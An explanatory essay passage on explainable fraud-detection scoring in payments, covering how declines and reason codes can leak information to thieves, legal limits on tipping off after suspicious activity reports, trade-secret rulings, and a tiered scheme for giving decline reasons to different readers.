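Thieves can learn about a fraud system even if its rules are unpublished, because every approval or decline gives them information. If a system refuses orders above a hidden amount between €0 and €500, a thief can halve the range with each attempt and find the cut-off to within €1 in nine tries. Velocity counts make this harder, since repeated attempts on one card raise its score, but thieves can switch cards.

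The bursts of retries in Ant International's payment histories suggest that this already happens, and that declines alone are enough for thieves to adjust their behaviour.

Stating why a payment was declined would help thieves get past the scorer faster. If a payment fails because of one of 20 features that the thief can change, testing them one at a time takes up to 20 attempts, while an accurate reason cuts this to one. Giving precise reasons at the checkout is therefore risky, but this is true of any scorer that can produce reason codes.

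Readable models are easier to copy. If a system reveals the exact probability from a logistic regression with 20 inputs, someone who can set all the inputs can recover the 20 weights and the constant from 21 well-chosen queries, because each answer gives one linear equation. Boosted trees with thousands of splits would take far more queries. But a checkout reveals only whether a payment went through, and a thief can't set inputs such as the card's average spending. A firm can largely remove this risk by never showing outsiders the score.

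A one-page scorecard is also easier to leak than a network with a billion parameters, a risk that worried the French bank in Quinten's cheque project. But analysts can replace a leaked rule the same day if they know what it does. Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether giving customers better reasons increases fraud losses, so the claim that interpretable scores help fraudsters rests on arguments like these. Those arguments justify keeping the scorecard confidential, but not choosing a model the firm's own staff can't read.

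### Reports to the authorities and trade secrets

Banks must report suspected crime to the authorities, and these reports need a different kind of reason. In the United States, a suspicious activity report includes a narrative of what happened. American financial institutions filed 4.7 million of these reports in fiscal year 2024, according to figures cited by Uddin, who also notes that the agency receiving them gives no guidance on using AI outputs in the narrative. Uddin proposes standard phrases based on SHAP values. These could help an analyst decide what to look at, but "amount, +1.3" doesn't describe anyone's conduct, so the narrative still has to describe the payments themselves.

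American law forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a suspicious activity report, or from disclosing information that would reveal one. EU law has a similar ban on "tipping off". The payments behind the report aren't secret, so the bank can tell a customer that it stopped a transfer because the receiving account was new.

A bank that normally explains every block could break this rule by going silent after filing a report, because a customer could infer from the silence that it had filed one. The safest approach is to choose the customer's message from the facts of the block alone, before anyone decides whether to file. Customers with frozen accounts may then get a vaguer answer than they deserve, because staff can't go beyond the standard message.

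In C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice held that a firm can't refuse an explanation simply by calling the logic a trade secret. The firm must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. The Court also rejected national rules that automatically deny access to trade secrets. In the US, Regulation B avoids most of this conflict because lenders must name the principal factors but can keep their weights and cut-offs private.

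### Full reasons inside, limited reasons outside

A firm can therefore keep one full record of each decision and show different parts of it to different people. When it scores a payment, it would store the inputs, the score, the model version, and any attribution and the method that produced it. Access could work as follows.

| Reader | What they see | What the firm holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the checkout | "Declined, please contact your bank" | All reasons |
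| Cardholder who has proved their identity | One or two true reasons and a way to clear the block | Weights, cut-offs and any report to the authorities |
| Fraud analyst | Score, payment history and attributions | Information about other customers that the case doesn't need |
| Model validator | The model itself, with freedom to test it | Nothing |
| Supervisor or court | The records it is entitled to demand | Nothing relevant to the demand |

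Requiring proof of identity is the main way to keep detailed reasons from thieves. Someone who has only a stolen card number sees only the checkout message, while the real cardholder can log in and learn more. This fails if the thief has taken over the account, so after a recent change of phone or password the bank should contact the customer through details it held before the change.

An explanation that arrives the next day is also of little use to thieves who retry within minutes, and the GDPR normally gives a firm a month to answer a request. A European bank could give a brief reason at once, as payment law expects, and a fuller explanation in response to a formal request.

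The reasons given to customers also need to be broad without being false. The bank can group related features, so that payments in the past ten minutes, payments in the past hour and cards tried on the device all become "unusual recent activity". But a broad phrase can hide the real cause. If the customer's age had pushed the score over the cut-off, "unusual recent activity" would be untrue, and in an American credit application it could also break the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

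The bank can test a phrase before using it by setting the features behind it to ordinary values and scoring the payment again. Suppose the headphones order's score drops from 80 to 61 with ordinary recent activity, but only to 77 with an ordinary amount. The cut-off is 75, so recent activity is a sound reason to give the cardholder and the amount isn't, even if SHAP ranked the amount first. With a model that reads raw payment histories, the bank can remove the last hour's payments and score the order again. With a scorecard, the analyst can subtract the points by hand.
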